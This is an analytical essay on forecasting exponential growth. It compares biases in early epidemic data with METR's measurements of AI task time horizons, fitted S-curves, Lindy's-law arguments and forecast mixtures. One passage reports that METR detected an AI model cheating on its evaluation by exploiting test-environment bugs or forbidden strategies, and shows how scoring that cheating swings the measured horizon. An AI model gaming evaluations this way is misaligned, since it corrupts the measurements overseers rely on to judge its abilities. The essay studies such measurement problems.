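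Statisticians call data censored when they end before an event has had time to happen. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, list censoring among the early biases and point out that exponential growth amplifies it. Half of all infections have happened within the last doubling time, so outcomes that take longer than that to appear are badly underrepresented. If death comes 21 days after infection and infections double every 6.4 days, only about a tenth of the infected people who will die have died so far. Dividing deaths by infections makes the disease look about a tenth as deadly as it is. Missing the mild cases makes it look deadlier, so a fatality figure from the first weeks can be too high or too low.

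The same recency effect distorts contact-tracing estimates of the generation time, which is the interval between a patient's infection and that of the person who infected them. Investigators usually start from a patient and look backwards for the infector. Because recent infections are so numerous, the infector is more likely to have been infected recently, so long intervals turn up too rarely. The frequency of a t-day interval in the sample is its true frequency multiplied by e^(−rt) and a constant.

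Modellers who calculate the growth rate from a reproduction number and these shortened intervals will overestimate it. Britton and Scalia Tomba show that in a simple standard model, where infectious periods vary a great deal, the overestimate is 50–100% for typical reproduction numbers of 1.5 to 2. In their Ebola-like example, generation times average 15 days with a standard deviation of 8.7, and the reproduction number is 1.7. The average interval shortens to about 12.5 days, and the growth rate is overestimated by only about 20%. Estimating the growth rate directly from the counts avoids this error, but a reproduction number calculated from that rate and the shortened intervals will be too low.

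### Why the outbreaks people notice look fast

Nobody fits a curve to an outbreak that ended after three cases, so early growth estimates come from outbreaks that survived. Rebuli (2018) notes that methods for estimating the reproduction number often overlook the probability that an outbreak fades out at the start. In a simple model where each infected person passes the disease to 1.7 others on average, 59% of introductions die out by chance. The other 41% account for practically all later cases, so a surviving outbreak is on average 2.4 times as large as the average over all introductions. This difference arises because surviving outbreaks grow unusually fast in their first few generations, before settling to the ordinary rate. The early cases are real, but their growth rate overstates how fast the disease will go on spreading.

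Missing the first infections has a similar effect on reproduction numbers. If surveillance begins late, the earliest recorded patients are attributed to too few infectors, so each infector seems to have infected more people than they did. Brizzi, O'Driscoll and Dorigatti (2022), in *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection*, correct for this by using an exponential growth model to fill in the missing generations. Investigators also overestimate reproduction numbers when they count travellers infected elsewhere as cases of local spread.

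An outbreak can also attract attention because noise inflated its estimated growth rate. Suppose 20 cities have the same true growth rate of 0.108 per day, and each city's estimate has a standard error of 0.1, about what the four daily counts from January gave. The highest of the 20 estimates will on average be near 0.295, which implies a doubling time of 2.3 days instead of 6.4, and that city will be in the news. The simplest protection is to estimate the rate again using only data from after the outbreak attracted attention, because those data didn't affect which outbreak was selected.

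### The time horizon as a measurement

METR infers time horizons from test results rather than counting them directly, as a hospital counts patients, but the same arithmetic applies as for case counts. If every measured horizon were twice the true one, correcting the error would make each projected date one doubling time later and leave the slope unchanged. If the proportional error grew as models improved, correcting it would also change the doubling time.

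In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR names the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and which tasks it includes can often shift a model's horizon by a factor of two in either direction. A factor of two is 131 days of progress at the doubling time METR measured for the period since 2023. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite and 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks that METR has kept private.

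Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of public AI research tasks. The model did far better than its predecessor on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the published tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects instead that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5–10%.

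The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. METR relies mostly on guesses for the longest tasks. In its January 2026 suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately overestimated, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. This especially inflates the horizons of the best models.

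METR estimated the effect of noise in the times by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggests that correcting for the noise would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction as small as 0% or as large as 60%. Correcting for the noise and removing the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about 5 hours 20 minutes.

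The curve that METR fits to each model's results can give a model a lower score for better performance. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make its slope gentler. This extends the curve further into the long tasks, where little data constrains it. Other reasonable curves lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Most of the alternatives METR tried gave lower values than the published ones, but within its already wide intervals.

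Some of these errors have changed the slope. An earlier version of the fitting procedure tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made progress look faster. Correcting it in March cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The new task suite METR introduced in January had made the slope steeper. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend. This resembles a new case definition, because the estimates changed without any AI system improving.

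Scoring rules can matter even more. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
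| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

The lowest and highest values are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 600 days at a doubling time of 131 days. METR considers none of the values a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly from other benchmark scores and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is sensible for assessing the model, but a forecaster can't use the judgment as new confirmation of the trend, because it already relies on the trend.

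Equal steps on METR's chart may not mean equal amounts of progress. METR's standard fit assumes that tasks get harder for AI systems in proportion to the logarithm of the time they take humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting difficulty follow any curve that never falls as human time rises. They fitted the same curve for all systems. Plotted against the logarithm of human time, the curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks were barely harder for AI systems than two-minute ones, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

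The new curve predicted results on tasks held out of the fit better than a straight line did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. For most individual AI systems, the results were too noisy to show which predicted better, and much of the overall gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis hardly changes estimates of where AI systems stand now, but it does change estimates for the GPT-4-era models at the start of the shorter fitting windows.

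Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a general ability score for each system, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, but only a rough measure in hours. The conversion to hours matters to anyone projecting when AI systems will manage a month of work, because tasks longer than 30 hours may not get harder at the same rate as the present ones.

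Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the observed exponential growth. The horizons are fitted without release dates, so the assumptions behind the fit didn't build in the trend. The trend's size also makes measurement error an unlikely explanation. The measured horizon rose about 200-fold in just under three years, from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If the first figure were half the true value and the last one twice the true value, the horizon would still have risen about 50-fold, with a doubling time of roughly 190 days instead of 140. That difference would ruin a two-year projection, but the horizon would clearly still have grown quickly.

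### A checklist before projecting

- Mark every change in testing, case definition, task suite or scoring on the chart. If one falls inside the fitting window, let the line jump there.
- Work out how much ascertainment would have had to rise to reconcile the fitted rate with slower estimates, and whether the starting share this implies is believable.
- Compare the growth rate with that of a series that depends less on testing, such as hospital admissions or deaths, allowing for the longer delay.
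- Find out whether the counts go by date of report or date of symptoms. For dates of symptoms, drop or scale up the most recent days.
- Convert a constant undercount into doublings and move the dates. Leave the slope alone.
- Refit using only data from after the outbreak or benchmark attracted attention.
- For a constructed measure such as the time horizon, recalculate the latest value under each defensible scoring rule and give the spread in days of trend.

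## Judging whether the growth will continue, slow down or speed up

A growth rate describes the period when it was measured. Correcting every counting error doesn't reveal how long the growth will last, and early data contain very little information about that.

### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

On a logistic curve, a quantity N approaches a ceiling K, and its proportional growth rate at any moment is

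r(1 − N/K).

When N is 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 5% below r. The level falls short by the same proportion. If E is the exponential that the curve followed at the very beginning, then

N = E(1 − N/K),

so at 5% of the ceiling the count is 5% below the exponential. The five January counts scattered around their fitted line by about 4%, which is enough to hide a gap of that size.

If the outbreak had been heading for a ceiling of 100,000 cases, the first count, 830, would have been 0.8% below the exponential, and the last, 4,515, would have been 4.5% below. A slightly flatter line would have accounted for most of that difference. With a ceiling of 8 billion, there would have been no measurable shortfall. Nobody could have told the two ceilings apart from these five counts, even though one is 80,000 times the other.

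*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a LessWrong post, explains that the only sign of the ceiling in early data from a sigmoid, or S-curve, is a slight slowing of exponential growth. Between 1% and 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate falls from 0.99r to 0.95r, where r is the rate far below the ceiling. The forecaster doesn't know r in advance and has to detect that 4% drop in data whose overall growth rate is usually uncertain by much more than 4%.

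S-curves fit past data impressively, but Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that they tend to predict future data poorly unless the measurements already run from before the inflection point to after it. The inflection point is the moment of fastest growth, halfway up a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues say the predictions are poor because data from the growth phase contain little information about the term that slows growth down. More measurements of the same phase don't help much. In the simulations in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, fits to points from only the left side of the inflection sometimes failed completely, and adding more such points did not fix them. A few points spread along the whole curve worked better than many at one end.

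Clear signs of slowing also come late. On a logistic curve, when the growth rate has fallen by a quarter, the inflection point is only 1.6 initial doubling times away. That is less than three days at the January rate, or about seven months for AI time horizons if they double every 131 days.

Some decisions don't require a precise estimate of the ceiling. If a region's hospitals fill up at 10,000 cases, a ceiling of 100,000 instead of 8 billion delays this by only a few hours at the January rate. The planner needs to know that the ceiling is well above 10,000, which is much easier to judge than its exact value.

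### Slower growth that never reaches a peak

Fitting a logistic curve assumes that a slowdown leads to a ceiling. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, showed why this assumption can fail in an epidemic under lockdown. They started from the standard model, which divides people into susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead), and added a group of susceptible people in confinement. People enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. If β is the infection rate and g is the rate at which infected people recover or die, infections grow at a rate of β − g before the lockdown. Afterwards the rate moves towards

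β·p/(p + q) − g.

The fraction p/(p + q) is the share of susceptible people who remain in circulation. If the resulting growth rate is negative, the epidemic peaks and declines. If it is positive, the epidemic keeps growing exponentially, but more slowly, until it runs out of people to infect. In both cases the line on a logarithmic chart bends downwards first, so the bend doesn't show which will happen.

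Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, two and a half weeks after schools and universities closed. It matched the past well, but the 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The lockdown produced a peak in 26% of the fitted cases and only slowed the spread in the other 74%. The peak came around 18 April, but this doesn't show that the 74% figure was wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which changed the conditions the projection was based on.

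They then repeated the exercise with artificial, noise-free data, using parameter values for which infections double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and eventually every 31 days after it, so confinement never brings them under control. Fitting only the growth phase still gave a 3% chance of control and a wide range of possible outcomes. This uncertainty arises because the method allows for noise, as any method for real data must. Without that allowance, perfect data from a known equation would in principle determine its parameters exactly.

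With the same values, a small difference in the share of confined people who return to circulation each day decides whether the epidemic peaks. That share is about 0.7%, and the epidemic would peak if it were below 0.32%. Early case counts can't distinguish between those two percentages, though data on people's movements might.

Castro and colleagues point out that fitted growth curves such as the generalised logistic cannot represent an epidemic that slows without stopping. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* reports that proportional growth in the 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak generally slowed during the first 61 days of reports. The paper's logistic scenario treats this slowing as the approach to a ceiling, with at least 85% of the cases it projects for January already counted. However, a shift to slower exponential growth would have looked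 similar in July.

### The dispute over AI time horizons

Kwa and colleagues considered an S-curve for their time horizons and found its inflection would lie far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025, and got an inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint appeared.

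Much of the disagreement comes from how each team measured errors. Kwa and colleagues minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two counts the same for a 4-minute horizon as for a 2-hour one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the raw times. Estimating 8 minutes for a 4-minute horizon then adds 16 squared minutes to the total error, while missing a 160-minute horizon by only 10% adds 256. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the most recent models, whose horizons had risen roughly linearly.

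Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times on the older tasks. Epidemiologists face the same choice, and in *Predictability*, the preprint of the Spanish study, Castro and colleagues fitted logarithms because a linear scale would have given too much weight to later dates.

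Ge and colleagues compared several curves by their average squared error in minutes. The typical miss in the table is the square root of that error.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Errors in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, S-curves | Success on individual tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Errors in logarithms | 340 | 18 minutes |
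| Two components, flexible curves | Success on individual tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, exponentials | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has the lowest error in the table, but it was fitted to minimise that measure of error. Comparing the two exponentials shows how much this matters. The two-component version includes METR's plain exponential as a special case, so it could not have done worse if both had minimised the same error, yet its error is more than eight times larger. The table is therefore weak evidence about which shape is right, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. The S-curve's typical error of 5 minutes is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the best models' horizons, which suggests that the curve is partly fitting noise.

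Their two-component model is more interesting because it gives a reason for growth to end. It makes the horizon proportional to

base ability × (1 + a multiple of reasoning ability).

Base ability comes from larger models and more training data. Reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024. Each component follows its own S-curve, and the two are multiplied together, so a new component can keep the product growing quickly while an old one levels off. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model implies a plateau soon after the second date unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

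Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of their model, a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflections. This version grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and finally stops growing. But in METR's data since 2019, doubling times are shorter in more recent windows, so growth has if anything sped up. The full model can reproduce a speed-up because reasoning starts to contribute partway through, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

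The preprint presents this as a plausible alternative and calls continued exponential growth plausible too. Its stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of its own. A later version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position* (2026), makes a much stronger claim in its subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although the abstract repeats the disclaimer. The analysis supports the weaker claim that the measurements don't rule out a plateau.

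Despite the disclaimer, later results also count against the single S-curve, because its inflection date implies a ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection, with a horizon of 138 minutes on the tasks used for the fit. On that curve, GPT-5 was already past the halfway point, so the ceiling can't be much more than twice its horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later in February 2026, reached about 3.4 times GPT-5's horizon on METR's newer tasks. Even its lower result on the private tasks alone is about twice GPT-5's, roughly the ceiling that the curve was supposed to approach gradually. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

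The long-run exponential was also wrong in the same direction. At its doubling time of 207 days, GPT-5's horizon would have grown 1.8-fold in those six months. So the new measurements are evidence against the single S-curve, but they don't confirm the exponential Kwa and colleagues fitted.

They also don't show whether the two-component model is right, because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. By then the best AI systems had reached the limits of METR's tasks, so their results on those tasks can't show whether progress has slowed. The problem is worse for tests scored from 0 to 100%, because those scores must eventually follow an S-curve however fast AI systems improve.

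### Curves that agree about the past

Better statistics don't resolve the dispute. One can treat METR's tasks like exam questions, giving each task a difficulty and each AI system an ability, and let ability follow different paths over time. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic or a power law can make it grow faster than exponentially, while a saturating curve makes it level off. All four fit the results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about equally well, with an average squared error of about 0.067 in their predicted success probabilities. Including older models, going back to 2019, barely helps tell the curves apart.

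Of the four curves, the saturating one almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually reach any horizon. A forecaster who wants a single probability has to weight the curves by something other than their fit to the data.

Growth faster than exponential belongs on that list as much as a plateau does. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared candidate curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of four measures of progress showed acceleration. One of the measures was METR's time horizon, so this result is not wholly independent of the evidence from METR's shorter windows.

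Whether growth appears to be accelerating also depends on the scale. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) contrasts METR's chart of AI systems, which curves upwards, with Epoch's index of general capabilities, which rises in a nearly straight line over much the same years. Similarly, a logistic curve has an inflection point on a linear scale, but on a logarithmic scale it bends downwards from the start. It is therefore more useful to ask whether an AI system will complete a month-long task by a certain date than whether AI progress has passed its inflection point, because the answer to the first question doesn't change with the scale.

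### Estimating how long a trend will last from its age

The age of a trend may indicate when its growth will end, even if the shape of the curve doesn't. The blogger Scott Alexander argued for this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but objects to using this as a reason to expect one to end soon.

Two of Alexander's examples are official projections. Where birth rates were falling, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline would slow, but it continued at the same pace. International projections repeatedly showed new solar installations leveling off, but they kept growing. His third example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted.

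He thinks the best approach is to understand the process behind a trend. For anyone who can't, he recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, which gives seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within the next two. Anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level should therefore either give a model of what will stop it or explain why they reject Lindy's law as the default.

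The 22% comes from assuming that someone looking at the trend has arrived at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seven-year-old trend will end within two years only if more than 7/9 of its life is over, and the chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. More generally, if the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution, a trend of age a lasts at least s more years with probability

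(a/(a + s))^α.

Alexander's figure requires α = 1, and he admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. The table shows how other values of α change the result for a seven-year-old trend.

| α | Chance of ending within two years | Median time left | Mean time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 21 years | infinite |
| 1 | 22% | 7 years | infinite |
| 2 | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |
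| 3 | 53% | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |

Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. With α = 1, seven years is the median, and the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. A mean of seven years would require α = 2, which gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years. Even with α = 1, the rule is very vague, since its central 90% interval for the time left runs from about four months to 133 years.

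Other kinds of process don't follow Lindy's law for any α. If a trend has the same chance of ending every year, its age doesn't affect how much longer it will last. If it uses up a fixed resource, an older trend is closer to its end, just as a person of 100 has fewer years left than a person of 50. Anyone who applies Lindy's law must already believe that the trend is neither kind of process, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

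The start date matters as much as α. If the trend began in 2017, a date Alexander also mentions, it has an 18% chance of ending within two years. That chance rises to about 45% if the trend began at the start of 2024, when METR's fastest window starts, and to about 54% if it began with the first reasoning model in September 2024. A forecaster can't combine the 89-day doubling time from the recent window with the seven-year age from the long one.

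Alexander also applies the rule to the time before a trend "changes shape", which includes speeding up. The 22% therefore covers acceleration as well as a slowdown. If growth did accelerate in 2024, the old trend has already ended by this definition, and the current one is young.

People argue about a trend once it has become striking, and most people hear of a fad near its peak. A trend under discussion is therefore more likely to be close to its end than we would estimate by assuming that we are observing it at a random moment.

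He chose examples in which forecasters expected growth to level off too soon, so they can't show how common that mistake is. Other examples would give the opposite impression. World population growth peaked about sixty years ago, as a rate. Processor clock speeds stalled, although processors' total computing power kept rising. Extending the January 2020 case counts by thirty days gave more than a billion cases. Each of his official examples also repeats one institution's error year after year, so what looks like many failures may have a single cause. Energy outlooks are also usually based on existing or announced policies, so part of the solar error may come from those policy assumptions.

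A fair test would list every trend of a certain kind that was seven years old on some past date, including forgotten ones, and count how many were still going two years later. Alexander doesn't offer one, but his examples do show that knowing a ceiling exists doesn't help a forecaster predict when growth will reach it. The Lindy figure is best used as a check on anyone who is nearly certain that a trend will continue or nearly certain that it will stop.

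### What the growth depends on

Critics of exponential projections reasonably complain that a chart showing only the rising part is an incomplete model, because nothing can grow exponentially forever. They would rather see an uncertain guess about the end of the growth than no guess at all.

Defenders of exponential projections reply that a guessed ceiling can be worse than none. People who draw an S-curve tend to place the present near the middle, and readers may trust the resulting plateau more than they should. Engineers treat the force of a spring as proportional to its stretch, but don't use the formula for large stretches, where it fails. A forecaster can likewise end the projection at a stated date.

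Both sides could accept a projection that includes what the growth depends on and an estimate of how long that can last. The estimate doesn't require fitting a ceiling to the data. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion by the spring of 2026. At that rate it would reach $9 trillion in another three years and exceed the present output of the world economy in a little more than four. So unless the world economy grows enormously, revenue growth at this rate must end by about 2030, even though there is no slowdown in the revenue figures so far. It will probably end sooner, because customers don't spend all their money on one company's product.

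For an epidemic without confinement, the standard model supplies the limit. Infections grow at the rate

g(R·s − 1),

where s is the share of people still susceptible and R is the basic reproduction number. If R is 2, growth stops when half the population has had the disease, and about 80% will have had it by the end. These figures come from knowing how the disease spreads, and no amount of curve-fitting in January 2020 could have supplied them. They would have corrected the LessWrong author's claim that everyone would be ill. But with cases doubling every two days, they would have changed the date by only a few days.

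COVID-19 slowed because people stayed apart. Castro and colleagues note that infections in most countries were still few compared with the population by July 2020. Changes in behaviour also helped to slow the Ebola epidemic in 2014. A model in which growth slows only as susceptible people run out gives an upper limit on how long growth can last, but it may badly overestimate the number of cases. To predict an earlier end, the forecaster has to predict how people will respond to the epidemic, and perhaps to the forecast itself.

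For AI systems, forecasters can study the supply of computing power, money and training data. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 131 days, and assume for illustration that half of its growth rate comes from more computing power and half from better methods. If companies stopped adding computing power and methods improved as before, the doubling time would become 262 days. Two years of growth would then multiply the horizon by 7 instead of 48. It would still grow exponentially, as an epidemic does when a lockdown isn't strict enough. To apply this calculation to a real forecast, forecasters would need to learn how much each input contributes and how long each can keep growing.

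Some of these inputs have more predictable limits than others. Forecasters know how long data centres take to build and roughly what they cost. According to Alexander, people who study the inputs think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. Limits on training data are harder to predict because researchers have repeatedly found new ways to generate data when existing sources ran short. Growth could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, which would increase the contribution from better methods.

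Knowing how a technology works can bias a forecaster toward predicting a slowdown, because the technology's limits are easier to see than whatever might replace it. The airspeed record kept rising because jet engines took over when propellers approached their limits. But replacements don't always arrive. Alexander says the record eventually stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. An engineer could have estimated each engine's limit, but would also have needed to know whether anyone would pay for the next engine to predict that the record would stop there.

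## Expressing model uncertainty as probabilities or scenarios

An interval from a single model shows how far off the result could be if the model's equation is right. It leaves out model uncertainty, which is the doubt about whether the equation is right.

The interval from a single fit can leave out much of the uncertainty in a projection. METR's fit to AI systems released since 2023 gave a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings. At 107 days per doubling that happens in March 2027, and at 161 days in October 2027. But the 89-day doubling time since 2024 gives January 2027, and the 207-day doubling time from the 2025 paper gives April 2028. Both dates fall outside the interval, although all three fits assume exponential growth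 and use overlapping METR data.

If a forecaster gives each model a weight, the variance of the date T splits into two parts:

Var(T) = average variance within the models + variance between their central dates.

A single model's interval includes only the uncertainty within that model. Here the interval from March to October corresponds to a standard deviation of 52 days. With weights of 29%, 41% and 29% on the three doubling times, the central dates have a standard deviation of 175 days. If each model is as uncertain as the one with the published interval, disagreement between the models accounts for more than 90% of the total variance.

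Forecasters have four main ways to account for model uncertainty. They can widen the interval to match past errors, mix several models, publish scenarios without probabilities, or give only bounds.

### Widening the interval to match past errors

A forecaster can use hindcasting to widen an interval without knowing what is wrong with the model. This means forecasting from the data available at some past date and comparing the result with what happened. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. For every possible starting year, they fitted their random walk with drift to the six most recent annual costs and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in total.

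The errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. A 95% interval from that formula would have contained the actual cost only about 85% of the time. Farmer and Lafond put this down to shocks that carry over from one year to the next, and changed the model to

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t − 1),

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, v is each year's new shock and θ is the share that carries over. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at almost every distance. They chose 0.63 because it produced that match, however. Estimates from the individual cost series averaged only 0.25, which still made the intervals too narrow. So the correction is largely a widening by past errors with a plausible mechanism attached.

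Doubling the squared error makes an interval about 1.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. A projection that was uncertain by a factor of 4 becomes uncertain by a factor of 4^1.4, or about 7.

This remedy covers some surprises that nobody modelled, because the past errors include sudden breaks in a trend. But it needs many similar forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Farmer and Lafond could pool dozens of technologies, and even their test may make the method look slightly better than it is, because they left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose full records showed no significant improvement. A forecaster at the time would not have had the full records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, finds that the field of advanced AI lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate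 against. Using a widening factor from technology costs is probably better than using none, but it assumes that AI trends break about as often as trends in those costs.

An interval based on past errors can contain the actual number about as often as it should and still not be very useful. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) compared 28 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from research teams. The baseline model predicted that deaths would stay at last week's level and based its uncertainty on earlier week-to-week changes. Its 95% intervals contained the actual number 88% of the time, a higher rate than 24 of the other 27 models achieved. Yet the Hub's combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline on a score that penalises both misses and unnecessary width.

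### Mixing several models

A mixture multiplies each model's probability by a weight and adds up the results, just as a forecast combines conditional projections. This gives a planner one probability for each date and preserves the disagreement between the models.

Averaging the models' dates would hide their disagreement. Suppose one model predicts that the working-month threshold will be reached within a few weeks of January 2027, and another within a few weeks of April 2028. A mixture of the two distributions, called a linear opinion pool, has two separate peaks. Averaging their percentiles, called a Vincent average, gives a single narrow peak around August 2027, when neither model expects the threshold to be reached. A Vincent average suits models that are noisy estimates of the same distribution. The pool suits rival hypotheses, and doubling times from different fitting windows are closer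 to these because they imply different accounts of whether growth has sped up.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) tested both methods on projections 3 to 12 months ahead, from four to nine teams per round. A pool that dropped the highest and lowest values did better than the Vincent average and was more reliable than any single model. The table compares the pool's intervals with those of the Forecast Hub, whose forecasts ran only one to four weeks ahead. Every interval was meant to contain 95% of the outcomes.

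| What the intervals covered | Combined forecast | Single models |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast Hub, deaths | 90% | 31% to 93% |
| Scenario Modeling Hub, cases | 79% | 40% (median) |
| Scenario Modeling Hub, hospital admissions | 80% | 42% (median) |
| Scenario Modeling Hub, deaths | 78% | 42% (median) |

The typical model in the Scenario Modeling Hub produced 95% intervals that missed the actual outcome more than half the time. Howerton and colleagues assessed calibration only on the scenarios closest to reality and excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over, so failed assumptions are not the main explanation. Combining the models removed most of the overconfidence, but about a fifth of the outcomes still fell outside the combined 95% intervals.

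The combined forecast in the Forecast Hub was rarely the best for any particular state and week, but it ranked in the top half of models more than 75% of the time. That consistency is useful to someone who can't tell in advance which model will be right.

Mixing models can't correct an error they all share. In four pandemic waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some of those waves, including North Dakota's and Florida's, the combined 95% intervals covered less than 80% of the outcomes. The Scenario Modeling Hub's central projection correctly identified only 24% of the periods of increase. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* reported a similar problem in local forecasts for hospitals in England, where a combined 90% interval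 contained 76% of the outcomes even 14 days ahead. Anyone projecting early exponential growth is working in the phase where these forecasters did worst, so even a good mixture's intervals probably need to be somewhat wider.

### When AI systems might reach a working month

The three doubling times for AI systems can be components of a mixture. A fourth component can represent a stall, in which growth stops before the horizon reaches a month. Early data can't show where growth would level off, but a forecaster can assign a stall a probability.

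The weights below are illustrative, because the fit to past data can't supply them.

| Component | Month reached | Weight | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | January 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| Doubling every 131 days | June 2027 | 35% | 60% |
| Doubling every 207 days | April 2028 | 25% | 85% |
| Stall | not reached | 15% | |

The median is June 2027, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The distribution has no finite mean, because in 15% of cases the date never comes.

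This table treats each date as exact, which makes the median fragile. Moving 11 percentage points of weight from the 131-day component to the 207-day one would push it from June 2027 to April 2028. It is more realistic to let the number of doublings still needed vary around 3.8, with a standard deviation of one doubling, to allow for errors in METR's measurement and for individual AI systems that lie above or below the trend. The probability that a component with doubling time D has reached a month after t days is then

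Φ(t/D − 3.8),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The weighted sum gives a 15% chance by the end of 2026, 45% by the middle of 2027, 66% by the end of 2027 and 83% by the end of 2028. The median moves to August 2027.

The next table varies the assumptions one at a time. The weights are in the order 89 days, 131 days, 207 days and stall.

| Assumptions | Median | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
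|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours; 25/35/25/15 | August 2027 | 66% | 83% |
| Faster growth: 45/30/10/15 | April 2027 | 76% | 84% |
| Slower growth: 10/30/45/15 | December 2027 | 53% | 81% |
| Stall 30%, the rest in proportion | November 2027 | 54% | 68% |
| Start at 6 hours | December 2027 | 51% | 76% |
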